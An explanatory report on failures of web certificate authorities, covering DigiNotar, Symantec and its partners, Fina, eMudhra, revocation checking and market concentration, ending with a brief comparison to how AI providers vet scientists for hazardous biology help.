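On Friday 2 September Fox-IT told DigiNotar that the intruder had breached the server for government certificates, and officials learned that they could not rule out false ones. The government activated its national crisis organisation at four o'clock that afternoon, according to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review of the response by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie). The next day the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and said it could not guarantee the security of its own websites.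 Most browser makers that still trusted the company then stopped.

The government also took over DigiNotar's certificate operations that Saturday, after talks with VASCO. Dirkx called this a leap in the dark because the legal basis was not fully settled. The takeover was meant to keep the company running while public bodies replaced the thousands of certificates still in use.

The certificates secured the system citizens used to log in to public services, as well as the vehicle and land registers and traffic with the tax authority. Nobody knew how many DigiNotar certificates each public body had, which processes depended on them or what would stop working without them. Logius had only started asking its customers that week. The government had never analysed the risks of the scheme as a whole, and Dirkx found that it had treated certificate policy as complete.

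Suddenly removing DigiNotar from every browser and operating system would have cut people off from these services, so the government persuaded Microsoft to delay an automatic update that would have made Windows reject DigiNotar's certificates. The delay was for one week and applied only in the Netherlands. Dutch users kept their access to public services but waited longer for protection against any false certificates still in circulation.

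Officials told lawyers to go back to filing court documents on paper, and IEEE Spectrum cited a newspaper report that the government was advising citizens to deal with it using pen and paper. The crisis organisation worked on the problem for nearly two weeks. All of DigiNotar's qualified and government certificates were revoked on 28 September, 25 days after the government withdrew its trust, and most of its remaining public certificates were revoked on 1 November. Even then, the tax authority kept using some DigiNotar certificates, with extra safeguards.

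Dirkx judged that the government acted quickly and well once it knew, and that public services escaped major disruption. This was partly luck, because the news arrived on a Friday, which gave officials a weekend to prepare, and many of those involved had recently taken part in a cyber-crisis exercise.

On 14 September the Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified certificates, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. VASCO now expected "significant" losses. Dutch prosecutors were looking into whether DigiNotar had been criminally negligent in taking so long to disclose the breach. These actions did not help the people in Iran whose mail the attacker may have read.

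### What the audits had missed

DigiNotar had been through the required audits. To issue government or qualified certificates, a company needed approval from an independent, accredited auditor, who carried out a full audit every three years and a partial one each year. DigiNotar's last audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in, and the ministry responsible for the scheme understood that the auditor had approved the company.

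In September, Fox-IT found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, and one weak password that gave access to every certificate server. Some of these faults had probably existed in March. An audit could follow the rules and still miss them, because audits ranged from a review of management procedures to a close examination of the technology. Dirkx found that the government's supervisors paid little attention to this difference and had not settled how many departures from the standards were acceptable, although almost every certificate company had some.

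Several bodies were supposed to supervise DigiNotar, but they relied on the same auditor. The ministry assumed that the company kept its systems separate and trusted the auditor to have checked. OPTA worked from audit reports and from warnings by the auditor or Logius. It usually asked for the reports around August, and it had not yet requested the March report when the crisis began. The supervisors therefore did little independent checking, and a mistake by the auditor could get past all of them.

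The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and disasters, also examined the public bodies that had depended on DigiNotar. In June 2012, the trade publication Computable reported the board's finding that the people in charge of these bodies were often too far removed from digital security to manage it properly. Dirkx thought that the government had relied too much on a good reputation and done too little to check quality, and noted that auditors never visited certificate companies unannounced.

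## Why did browsers stop trusting Symantec, and why did it take years?

Symantec, an American security company and one of the largest certificate authorities, lost browser makers' trust because its staff and partners had for years issued certificates without the required checks. It also repeatedly gave browser makers an incomplete account of the problem. There was no known intruder, unlike in the break-ins at DigiNotar and Comodo's partner. Google imposed its first sanction in October 2015, but Chrome did not reject the last of Symantec's certificates until late 2018.

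Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010. Its brands also included Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, according to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018). Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* is the fullest record of what went wrong. It lists findings and allegations with Symantec's replies, and Symantec confirmed that the information was accurate.

### Test certificates for other people's domains

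An authority can safely test its systems with domain names it owns. Between 2009 and 2015, Symantec's staff also used unregistered names and, without asking the owners, names that belonged to others, including Google. Browsers would accept the certificates issued in these tests.

In mid-September 2015 Google discovered that Thawte had issued a pre-certificate for google.com, the version of a certificate that an authority prepares for public logging. SecurityWeek reported that Google found it in the logs of Certificate Transparency, a system Google had launched in 2013. Anyone can read these logs, and outsiders can check that nobody has removed or altered an entry. A browser can refuse a certificate without cryptographic proof that it is in a log. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, although logging doesn't prevent an authority from issuing a false one. Chrome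 already required logging for extended-validation certificates issued from 2015 onwards, and the google.com pre-certificate was of this type.

Symantec first reported 23 test certificates covering five organisations, in what it called a "Final Report". Google's engineers then found several more in the logs with a few minutes' work (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec searched again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never existed. It eventually published at least three versions of the report.

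In one version of its report, Symantec blamed specific individuals for breaking company policy, and it dismissed three employees. In a version that covered the unregistered domains, it gave broader causes. Symantec had kept issuing certificates for such domains after industry rules banned this in April 2014. Its testers could order certificates through old tools without a review, and the staff who checked applications sometimes skipped steps when a colleague made the request. Mozilla concluded from the numbers that the practice appeared common at Symantec, which makes the dismissals look like a poor remedy.

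Most of these certificates posed little danger because they were for unregistered domains, which have no visitors to deceive. The ones for real sites were more serious because Symantec's staff could access the private keys. Symantec said no test certificate had left its network. Mozilla doubted this because a certificate for www.google.com was in a public log, although a log entry does not include the private key and so would not have let an outsider impersonate Google.

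Sleevi, an engineer on Google's Chrome team, was especially concerned that Symantec could not establish the scale of the problem even after a warning and an audit. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016 onward and to undergo further audits, but Chrome continued to accept its certificates. Symantec did not finish revoking the test certificates until March 2016, when it also found six more.

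### What a forgotten demonstration page revealed

Andrew Ayer, the founder of the certificate-management company SSLMate, had built a tool that searches the public logs for certificates covering a given domain. *Alum Adventures* (Ayer, 2017) describes how Ayer set up a demonstration with example.com, a name reserved for documentation, and then forgot about it. Six months later, Ayer noticed four new certificates from Symantec, three of which named a South Korean company, CrossCert, as the holder.

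Ayer searched the logs for similar certificates and found 104 more, almost 100 of them issued to a company called "test" in "Test, South Korea". ICANN, which owns example.com, confirmed that it had not authorised the four certificates for that domain. On 19 January 2017 Ayer published the findings on Mozilla's policy mailing list.

Ayer told SearchSecurity that nine of the 108 certificates contained at least one domain name that nobody had validated. In the other 99, the unvalidated detail was the company name. The nine were potentially more dangerous, because browsers check the domain name but not the company name.

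CrossCert had issued the example.com certificates on 14 July 2016, six weeks after Google's logging requirement took effect. Without that requirement, they might never have appeared in a public log. Even so, six months passed before anyone reported them, and Ayer came across them by chance.

Symantec counted 127 certificates, all issued through CrossCert. Of these, 21 dated from 2010 to 2012 and the rest from July 2016 on. Symantec cut off CrossCert's access on the day of Ayer's report. The next day, it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

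### How CrossCert overrode the warnings

CrossCert, a registration authority for Symantec, had unusually wide powers. It could check an applicant, approve the order and have Symantec's systems issue the certificate without anyone at Symantec looking at it. Three other companies, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, had the same powers. Medin (2017), writing for Symantec in *Symantec Response T*, explained that the partners offered local language skills and knowledge of local business.

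After the 2015 incident, Symantec added a filter to catch test certificates in its own and its partners' orders. The filter searched each order for the word "test", famous brand names and phrases common in scam addresses. It blocked any order that matched until an authorised person had reviewed it and cleared the flag.

Symantec allowed people to clear flags because many matches were innocent. Its example was www.flatestimate.com, which contains the letters "test". Nobody could override the technical checks, such as the minimum key length. Software could run those checks using only the order, but it could not verify that CrossCert had contacted the applicant.

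Symantec let CrossCert's staff clear the flags on CrossCert's orders. In October 2016 CrossCert began offering trial certificates so customers could check whether their users' software accepted Symantec's roots before buying more. In its first account, Symantec (2017) reported that CrossCert wrote "test" in place of the customer's name to make these certificates easy to find and cancel later. The filter flagged them, and CrossCert's management overrode the flags without consulting Symantec. Three of the four example.com certificates raised no flag because they contained "example" but not "test".

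Symantec's software logged the overrides, but Symantec admitted it did not review the logs. According to Medin, staff cleared most flags after looking into them, so a single override would not have attracted attention. But in three months CrossCert issued 93 certificates to an organisation called "test", which even a simple monthly report would probably have shown.

After the 2015 incident, Symantec also retrained its own staff but not its partners' staff, reasoning that partners could not use the internal tool involved. That lesson was too narrow, because CrossCert, one of those partners, did not need the tool to repeat the same bad practice of issuing real certificates as tests.

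### What Symantec knew about its partners' audits

Symantec trained the partners and set them annual exams, but it relied on outside audits to find out whether the partners checked applicants. Symantec (2017) confirmed this in answers to Mozilla on 12 February, when it also announced it was ending the programme. The table combines Symantec's figures for April 2017 with the main faults in each partner's audits.

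| Partner | Certificates still active | Main problem with the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Certisign | 13,521 | Errors in earlier audit letters; 2016 audit overdue |
| CrossCert | 10,603 | Auditor left out some of the issuing certificates |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | Unlicensed auditor until 2016, then a very bad report |
| Certisur | 2,935 | No audit against the industry's Baseline Requirements |

CrossCert had passed its latest audit, which covered the year to June 2016. The auditor, Ernst & Young's Korean office, checked a sample of 25 certificates. If 1% of the certificates had been faulty, a random sample of that size would have had only a 22% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵). To save money, the auditor also excluded some of the intermediate certificates that CrossCert used, and it did not mention this in its report.

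Symantec argued that the audit could not have caught the 127 certificates, because CrossCert had issued all of them outside the year the audit covered. That is true, but CrossCert had also kept incomplete records of its telephone calls to verify applicants. An auditor who examined more files might have noticed the gaps. Because of them, Symantec could not show that CrossCert had properly checked its genuine customers.

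Symantec had a much clearer warning about Certsuperior, its Mexican partner. Certsuperior had used an auditor that was not licensed for the work, which Symantec's compliance staff noticed only in 2016. A licensed auditor, Deloitte, then found that people without the proper clearance could reach applications and that untrained staff had run the company's network security scans. Certsuperior's published statement of its procedures was illegible.

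Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the faults, and Deloitte confirmed that they were fixed. But Symantec did not review the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime or tell Mozilla about the report. Symantec said it would have disclosed the faults if Certsuperior had failed to correct them. Browser makers therefore did not know that a partner whose certificates they were accepting had been working badly.

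In other cases Symantec had the evidence and missed it. In April 2017 it acknowledged that it and its auditor, KPMG, had overlooked the absence of some required audits. Mozilla observed that serious faults in a partner's audit did not count against Symantec in its main audit. A browser maker that read only the main audit could have missed them.

### Was it 127 certificates or 30,000?

On 23 March 2017 Google proposed that Chrome gradually stop accepting all of Symantec's existing certificates. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces the proposal, in which Sleevi wrote that an initial set of 127 certificates had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec replied the next day in a statement that *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces in full. The company called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading", put the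 number of mis-issued certificates at 127, and said that they had harmed no consumers.

Symantec counted certificates that someone had shown to be wrong. Google's figure matches the number of active certificates that the four partners had approved, which Symantec put at about 11,600 for CrossCert and 20,000 for the other three. Nobody had shown that most of these were wrong, but Google argued that nobody could vouch for the checks behind them, because Symantec had not supervised the partners and the audits were unreliable.

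Most of the 30,000 certificates were probably accurate, since the partners' customers were largely real organisations that wanted certificates for their own sites. Google's description of the whole set as part of a growing "scope of misissuance" obscured this. But a certificate is supposed to be evidence that someone made the checks, and if those checks weren't reliable, even an accurate certificate was accurate only by luck.

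Symantec's public figure of 127 faulty certificates soon proved too low. By late April it had found errors in 228 certificates from one partner alone, Certsuperior, or about 5% of the 4,316 it had reviewed. Some errors were minor, such as spelling mistakes and an outdated name for Mexico City, but in other cases the documents did not support what the certificate stated. Symantec revoked all 228 within 24 hours.

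The disagreement about numbers affected what Symantec had to do next. Medin argued that revoking all the partners' certificates would disrupt honest customers, and that an authority should revoke certificates only where there was a clear security risk. Symantec promised to recheck CrossCert's customers from scratch and to review the other partners' files. Sleevi replied that the industry's rules required an authority to revoke improperly issued certificates within 24 hours, and asked whether Symantec thought it could ignore rules it disagreed with. Mozilla added that Symantec would be reviewing the partners' own records, which the bad audits had made suspect.

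Symantec's claim that nobody was harmed is harder to test. Neither Google's proposal nor Mozilla's list identifies a victim, and many of the 127 certificates were valid for only a few days or weeks before CrossCert cancelled them. The case against Symantec was therefore about the risk it had created by letting outsiders create certificates for any site without monitoring how they used that power.

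### The other charges, including those Mozilla dropped

Another serious entry on Mozilla's list was that, since 2009, Symantec had signed certificates linking the US government's internal certificate system to Symantec's own roots, so browsers accepted certificates from government issuers that had never passed the usual audits. Symantec had known of problems with the arrangement since 2014 but left the last link in place until it expired in July 2016. IdenTrust, another authority, had made a similar link but revoked it about a week after Mozilla raised the matter.

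Symantec had also given UniCredit its own intermediate certificate, which UniCredit used to issue certificates that broke the industry's rules. UniCredit never produced an acceptable audit. Symantec told it to stop issuing but left the intermediate valid so that UniCredit could wind down its operations. In October 2016 UniCredit issued another certificate anyway, and Symantec then revoked the intermediate.

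In April 2017, Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, sorted the charges by severity and struck out three for lack of evidence:

- An outside researcher had alleged that customers could take control of one another's certificates through a weakness in Symantec's ordering system. Symantec could not reproduce the problem, and Mozilla found no compelling evidence against its account.
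- Mozilla had suspected that Symantec was ignoring certificates from other partners. It accepted Symantec's assurance that only the four could issue website certificates.
- The third charge concerned two intermediate certificates that seemed to lack proper audits. Sleevi objected that the new audits Symantec had supplied did not cover the right rules, and Mozilla restored this charge four days later.

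The second charge may have been stronger than Mozilla's decision suggests. In its answers that month, Symantec listed six former partners whose earlier checks still supported 340 active certificates. It had no audits for any of the six, including e-Sign, which Mozilla had named in the charge.

Mozilla also gave Symantec credit for its "swift and comprehensive" closure of the partner programme and for reporting several technical mistakes itself.

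### How Chrome withdrew its trust in stages

Browser makers were responsible for some of the delay. Symantec's audits for the year to November 2015 had disclosed the test certificates, missing partner audits and employees with unauthorised access to the issuing system. Mozilla raised no objection at the time and later decided that it would be unreasonable to punish Symantec for those reports alone. Symantec said in *Issue V* that it had written to Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple in September 2016 about two customers whose audits were inadequate, and that it had received no reply until the end of March 2017.

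Once Google decided to act, the main obstacle was the number of sites that depended on Symantec. Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in January 2015. It accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox's statistics, although Google noted that busy sites inflated this figure. Google feared that if it removed Symantec at once, users would see so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them.

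In March 2017, Google proposed that Chrome gradually reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine, and immediately stop giving Symantec's extended-validation certificates a special display. Four months of argument followed, and Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, judged the final plan significantly milder. The plan postponed the first major cut-off from August 2017 to April 2018, partly to avoid the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems.

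Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the stages as Google carried them out:

- Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems had issued after 1 December 2017.
- Chrome 66, scheduled for April 2018, rejected those issued before 1 June 2016.
- Chrome 70, in October 2018, rejected all the rest. Google applied this to a small share of users first and extended it to everyone over several weeks.

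Google chose June 2016 as the cut-off because Symantec had been required to log all its certificates from that date. Outsiders could examine the newer certificates but had no complete list of the older ones, so Chrome stopped trusting the older ones first. Chrome could now reject an authority's certificates by date, as Gervase Markham had wanted Firefox to do in 2011. Since 2024, browser makers have again used cut-off dates when they stopped trusting an authority.

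According to *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018), Chrome checked a site by comparing the keys in its certificate chain with a list of 58 Symantec keys. If a key matched and the chain included none of 11 exempted keys, Chrome looked at the date on the site's certificate.

The same study applied Chrome's rules to the million most popular sites in February 2018, and to the "www" version of each address. About 1.01 million of these addresses supported encryption. Chrome 66 would reject the certificates of 11,510 of them, including icloud.com and tesla.com, and Chrome 70 would reject those of another 91,627. A little over six months after Google announced its final plan, about 10% of the encrypted addresses still needed new certificates. The total that had to change was higher, because some sites had already switched.

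Mozilla planned to follow almost the same timetable in Firefox. Both browsers made exceptions for intermediate certificates that Google and Apple ran under Symantec's roots. Markham (2017) justified the exceptions in *Mozilla’s Plan for Symantec Roots* on the grounds that nobody had questioned how the two companies ran these certificates and that moving off them within a year was unrealistic. Google benefited from an exception to a penalty it had helped to design, although it was already moving its sites to its own root.

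### Was Symantec too big to drop?

Symantec argued that its size made distrust dangerous. In an April 2017 counter-proposal, it said it secured more than 80% of the world's online shopping transactions. It also described customers whose devices and phone apps accepted only certificates from Symantec's roots, so switching would mean rewriting the software. Some large organisations did not know everything that depended on their certificates, and expected planning a move to take months or even years. Symantec offered more audits instead.

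Some of these difficulties were real. During the transition, Sleevi explained that certain desk phones and payment terminals could not accept certificates from a new issuer. Sites that served both these devices and ordinary browsers needed to separate them, for example by giving the old devices their own address. Much of the software in Fedora, a version of Linux, could not handle the exceptions for Google and Apple, so Fedora's developers considered continuing to trust three of Symantec's roots in full.

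Symantec got more time than DigiNotar partly because it was larger. Browser makers had dropped DigiNotar within days, but nineteen months passed between Google's proposal on Symantec and the scheduled release of Chrome 70. DigiNotar was also more urgent because someone was using a false DigiNotar certificate against people in Iran. Nobody knew of a similar attack using Symantec's certificates, so browser makers could let sites switch gradually.

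Symantec also won better terms than a small authority could have expected. It could keep its customers by selling them certificates from another authority, which would run the infrastructure and do the checking and issuing. Meanwhile, Symantec could rebuild its own systems and apply to become a trusted issuer again.

Browser makers removed Symantec as an issuer despite its size, once they could do so in stages and had seen a second failure follow the first. Its removal contradicted Eddy Nigg's 2011 warning, made when Mozilla kept the smaller Comodo, that any authority with enough customers could survive any failure.

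On 2 August 2017, six days after Google published its final plan, Symantec announced that it was selling its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival authority. DigiCert began moving customers to its own systems and replacing their certificates before the deadlines. DigiNotar had gone bankrupt within a month of its exposure, but Symantec still had a business to sell, probably because the slow timetable had given its customers little reason to leave at once.

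## How did one issuer's failure become everyone's problem?

An attacker stole a Comodo partner's password, an intruder took over DigiNotar's servers, and Symantec let its partners issue certificates almost unsupervised. These failures had little in common, but each endangered people who had never dealt with the company. Four features of the certificate system explain why. Any authority could issue a certificate for any website. The website's owner usually could not see the false certificate. Revoking a certificate did not reliably protect the people an attacker was targeting. And browser makers hesitated to reject a large authority because many honest sites depended on it.

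### One failure among hundreds of issuers

Suppose n authorities can each sign for any website, and each independently has probability p of a serious failure in a given year. One authority avoids failure that year with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 authorities has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.5%. A failure would therefore occur somewhere about once a decade, even though each authority would fail only about once in a thousand years. If the site's own authority were perfect, the chance would fall only from 9.52% to 9.43%, because the 99 others could still fail. Estimates of how many separate organisations could issue certificates range from about 200 to 700, which would put the chance between 18% and 50%.

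Real certificate authority failures are not independent. Serrano, Hadan and Camp (2019), in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, examined more than 1,300 reports, most of them from Mozilla's bug tracker, and catalogued 379 incidents up to January 2019. Eleven were break-ins at an authority, a partner or a reseller, all between 2008 and 2018, an average of one a year. If break-ins were independent and equally likely each year, about seven of those eleven years should have had at least one. Only three did, with one break-in in 2010, nine in 2011 and one in 2018. On the same assumptions, the chance of nine or more in a given year would be about one in a million. Closer scrutiny after the Comodo attack may explain part of the cluster, but the same person claimed responsibility for the attacks on both Comodo and DigiNotar.

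When failures cluster, more years have none for the same average failure rate, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one. The formula also doesn't show how bad the worst years are, when browser makers have to deal with several compromised authorities at once. An attacker who fails to break into a well-defended authority can also try another, so the weakest authorities matter more than an average suggests.

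Authorities also vouch for one another, so a weakness in one can spread to companies that look separate. In October 2026 a researcher reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains that such a key should be a random 384-bit number, which nobody could find by guessing. All eight of eMudhra's keys were below 256, and one was 4. Helme recovered them all from the public certificates in under a second. Sectigo, as Comodo's certificate business is now called, had signed the same eight keys under one of its own roots in May 2025, so software that trusted Sectigo was exposed even if it had never trusted eMudhra.

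### What the owner of a website could not see

Before public logs existed, a site's owner might learn of a false certificate only if the authority admitted it or a user happened to notice it, as in the DigiNotar case. Certificate Transparency's public logs let owners search for such certificates themselves, but detection still depends heavily on someone searching, as the case of Fina, a Croatian authority, shows.

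Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to translate site names into network addresses. A device can't look up names until it has connected to the service, so it has to reach the service by number, and the service's certificate has to cover that number as well as a name. Anyone who could impersonate the service could see which sites people were looking up and send them to the wrong ones.

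Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said it had been testing its issuing system and had entered the addresses wrongly. The certificate Cloudflare reproduced named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the other domain names on the twelve certificates were unregistered. Symantec's staff and partners had issued similar test certificates a decade earlier.

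The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months. Cloudflare runs logs itself and has a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates, but that service did not send alerts for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had not switched on alerts for all its domains, because it had so many certificates that its staff could not keep up with the alerts.

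Outsiders found the certificates first. Someone posted about them on the technology forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports sent through its security reporting channel. They began investigating on 3 September, after a report on a public mailing list. The same day, Zhang (2025) reported three of the still-valid certificates to Mozilla's policy list in *Incident Report*.

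Once Cloudflare started looking, it used the logs to list nine of the certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, and it soon had all twelve. It also checked every logged certificate for Cloudflare's other names and found no more unauthorised ones. DigiNotar never compiled a complete list of its false certificates. Microsoft began blocking Fina's certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. By the end of that day, other participants in the discussion Zhang had started had searched the logs for more of Fina's mistakes and found an apparently unauthorised certificate for an address assigned to Oracle, as well as certificates with malformed names.

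Cloudflare could not tell from the logs who held the private keys. Fina said that the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this. Cloudflare saw no evidence that anyone had used the certificates, although it could not have seen an attack on a victim's own network. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not, which limited the number of possible victims.

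Logging did not make Fina more careful either. On 6 November 2024 Fina revoked three of the certificates within five minutes, which suggests that someone there had noticed a problem, but it then issued six more.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most software that looks up site names does not require certificates to be logged, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well against anyone whose software trusted Fina. Browsers are stricter, though Firefox began requiring logging only in version 135, and only on desktop computers, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*.

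The eMudhra case had the same gap. Anyone who worked out the keys could have signed false certificates and kept them out of the logs. No website certificates from the eight intermediates appeared in the logs, and Chrome would have rejected any that were unlogged. Chrome users were therefore safe by default. But Helme pointed out that programs such as Python, Java and the download tool curl do not check the logs, so the absence of these certificates from the logs does not prove that nobody forged one.

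Google wants to close this gap with a new kind of certificate, described in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026). An authority would sign a batch of certificates at once, and each site would send browsers a short mathematical proof that its certificate belonged to the batch. Because the batch is public, an authority could not issue a certificate in secret. It could still put a false certificate in a batch, and someone would have to notice it. Google plans to start in early 2027 with companies that already run logs and to add other authorities from the third quarter.

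### Why revocation failed under attack

A browser can check with an authority's server whether a certificate is still valid. When the server didn't respond, browsers generally connected anyway, which is called "soft fail". The alternative, "hard fail", is to refuse the connection.

*No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on Chrome engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, sets out their practical reasons. Hotel and café networks often block status servers until a guest has logged in, and the servers sometimes break down. Under hard fail, anyone who knocked out an authority's status server could also have cut off access to all its customers' sites.

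But soft fail doesn't protect users when they most need it. To use a revoked certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and anyone who can do that can usually block the status check as well. When the attacker presents the revoked certificate, the browser sends the authority a status request, which the attacker blocks. The browser then loads the page because it received no answer.

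Langley tested this three days after the Comodo attack and published the results in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). A program let the browser reach secure sites but returned an error to every status check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign that the checks had failed. Firefox 3.6 only removed the special display for extended-validation certificates. Chrome showed an indicator that Langley expected many people to ignore. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared soft fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

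A website can send the authority's signed status answer along with its certificate, so the browser doesn't have to request it. An attacker close to the website, rather than to the user, cannot easily block every visitor's status checks, but can save a "good" answer before the certificate is revoked and keep sending it until it expires, typically a few days later.

DigiNotar's server did answer the status checks, so soft fail was not the main problem there. The server returned "good" for the false certificate because the company did not know the certificate existed.

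Browser makers got around soft fail by sending lists of revoked certificates to browsers in advance. Google announced this plan for Chrome in 2012. An attacker then has to block the browser's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one status check during an attack. But in 2025 Chrome's list held only about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025).

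Since version 137, desktop Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the public logs and updated it every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kilobytes a day, while the authorities' own lists total 300 megabytes. Mozilla includes every revocation because authorities give no reason for about half of them, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Google, by contrast, is considering revocation requirements for its new certificates that cover only stolen or exposed keys. Read literally, these would exclude a certificate that an authority had issued to an impostor, since nobody has stolen the impostor's key.

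Live status checks are disappearing. Let's Encrypt, a free, automated authority, switched off its status server on 6 August 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The server had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt made the change mainly for privacy, because every request revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Firefox planned to stop making these checks for domain-validated certificates in version 142. Most browsers that still make them continue to use soft fail, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025).

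The newer methods worked quickly in the eMudhra case but did not protect everyone. According to Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight certificates on 17 October 2026, the day the researcher reported them. Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. eMudhra also revoked the certificates, but many programs other than browsers ignore revocations and stayed exposed until their makers released an update. Jackson warned that even on a Mac that had received Apple's block, the built-in version of curl still accepted the certificates. Many programs install or update themselves by downloading code and running it without any further check, so an attacker with a false certificate and control of the network could replace that code.

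### Why customers and browsers stay with large issuers

A company buying a certificate has little reason to pay for a safer authority. It cannot inspect an authority's servers or watch the staff check applicants. Even if it could identify the safest authority, an attacker could still get a false certificate for the company's site from the least careful one. In the example with 100 authorities, buying from a perfect one lowers the company's risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

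Asghari and colleagues found that buyers pay for reputation and extra services. Buyers also want to know that browsers will not suddenly reject their certificates. Browser makers find the largest authorities the hardest to remove, so a buyer can sensibly choose one of them without knowing whether it is well run. Each such choice makes that authority larger and harder to remove.

The most serious penalty an authority faced was for browser makers to stop trusting its certificates, but this threat was least credible against the largest authorities. In March 2013 a single issuing certificate belonging to GoDaddy had signed 26% of all valid website certificates. If browser makers had rejected it, visitors to a quarter of the sites with certificates would have seen warnings until those sites got new ones. News of a break-in could even help the big companies, because worried customers looked for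 a well-known name.

Symantec's size delayed its removal but did not prevent it. The rise of free certificates did not make the market less concentrated. In figures that Serrano and colleagues took from several public logs in March 2019, Let's Encrypt had about two-thirds of unexpired certificates, and the top three authorities together had 96%.

A small authority can also be hard to remove if one country relies on it, as the Dutch government found with DigiNotar. After Mozilla blocked eMudhra's certificates and removed its root, Firefox users reported that two Indian government sites would no longer load, including the one where small businesses register. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public record of the incident, links both reports to the case. Mozilla acted anyway because anyone could work out the keys, and there was no way to make them secret again.

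### How often was it an attack?

Comodo and DigiNotar were attacked, but most authority failures happen in other ways. Only 11 of the 379 incidents in the catalogue (2.9%) were break-ins. The most common type, at 38.5%, was a certificate with details that broke the industry's rules. The table shows what caused the incidents, as far as Serrano and colleagues could tell.

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
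|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 91 | 24.0% |
| Misunderstanding or ignorance of the rules | 69 | 18.2% |
| Business decisions, including testing | 52 | 13.7% |
| Individual human error | 37 | 9.8% |
| Faulty internal procedures | 29 | 7.7% |
| Poor checks on applicants | 24 | 6.3% |
| Poor security | 15 | 4.0% |
| Other or unknown | 62 | 16.4% |

Bugs, misunderstandings, human error and faulty procedures account for about 60% of cases. In the cases caused by business decisions, the authority knew the rules and put its own interests first, for example by backdating certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method, or by selling certificates for intercepting traffic.

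These shares count incidents without weighing the harm each one did, so a certificate with a badly formatted field counts the same as the DigiNotar break-in. The catalogue also overrepresents mistakes that are easy to find. Software can scan the public logs for badly formatted certificates, and the researchers thought such tools helped explain why they found 135 incidents in 2017, more than in all earlier years combined. A successful attack that nobody noticed would not appear at all. Authorities can't be relied on to supply the missing cases, since they reported only 67 of the 379 incidents themselves.

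In 33 of the known incidents, an authority issued false certificates or could have done so. Poor checks on applicants caused 15 of these, and software bugs caused nine. Poor security, the category that includes most of the break-ins, caused five. Business decisions caused three, and a misunderstanding of the rules caused one. Stronger defences against intruders would therefore have done little to prevent most of these incidents.

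## Who vets scientists for hazardous AI access today, and what would a shared body change?

The companies that run AI models (AI providers) check applicants, as certificate authorities do. They withhold some help with biology and chemistry from the public because it could help someone make a weapon, but they make exceptions for scientists they have vetted. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own vetting programmes. A shared body would check a scientist once and attest the result to several providers.

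### Why scientists need exceptions

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The same capabilities help people develop medicines, and harmful and legitimate work can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warned that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

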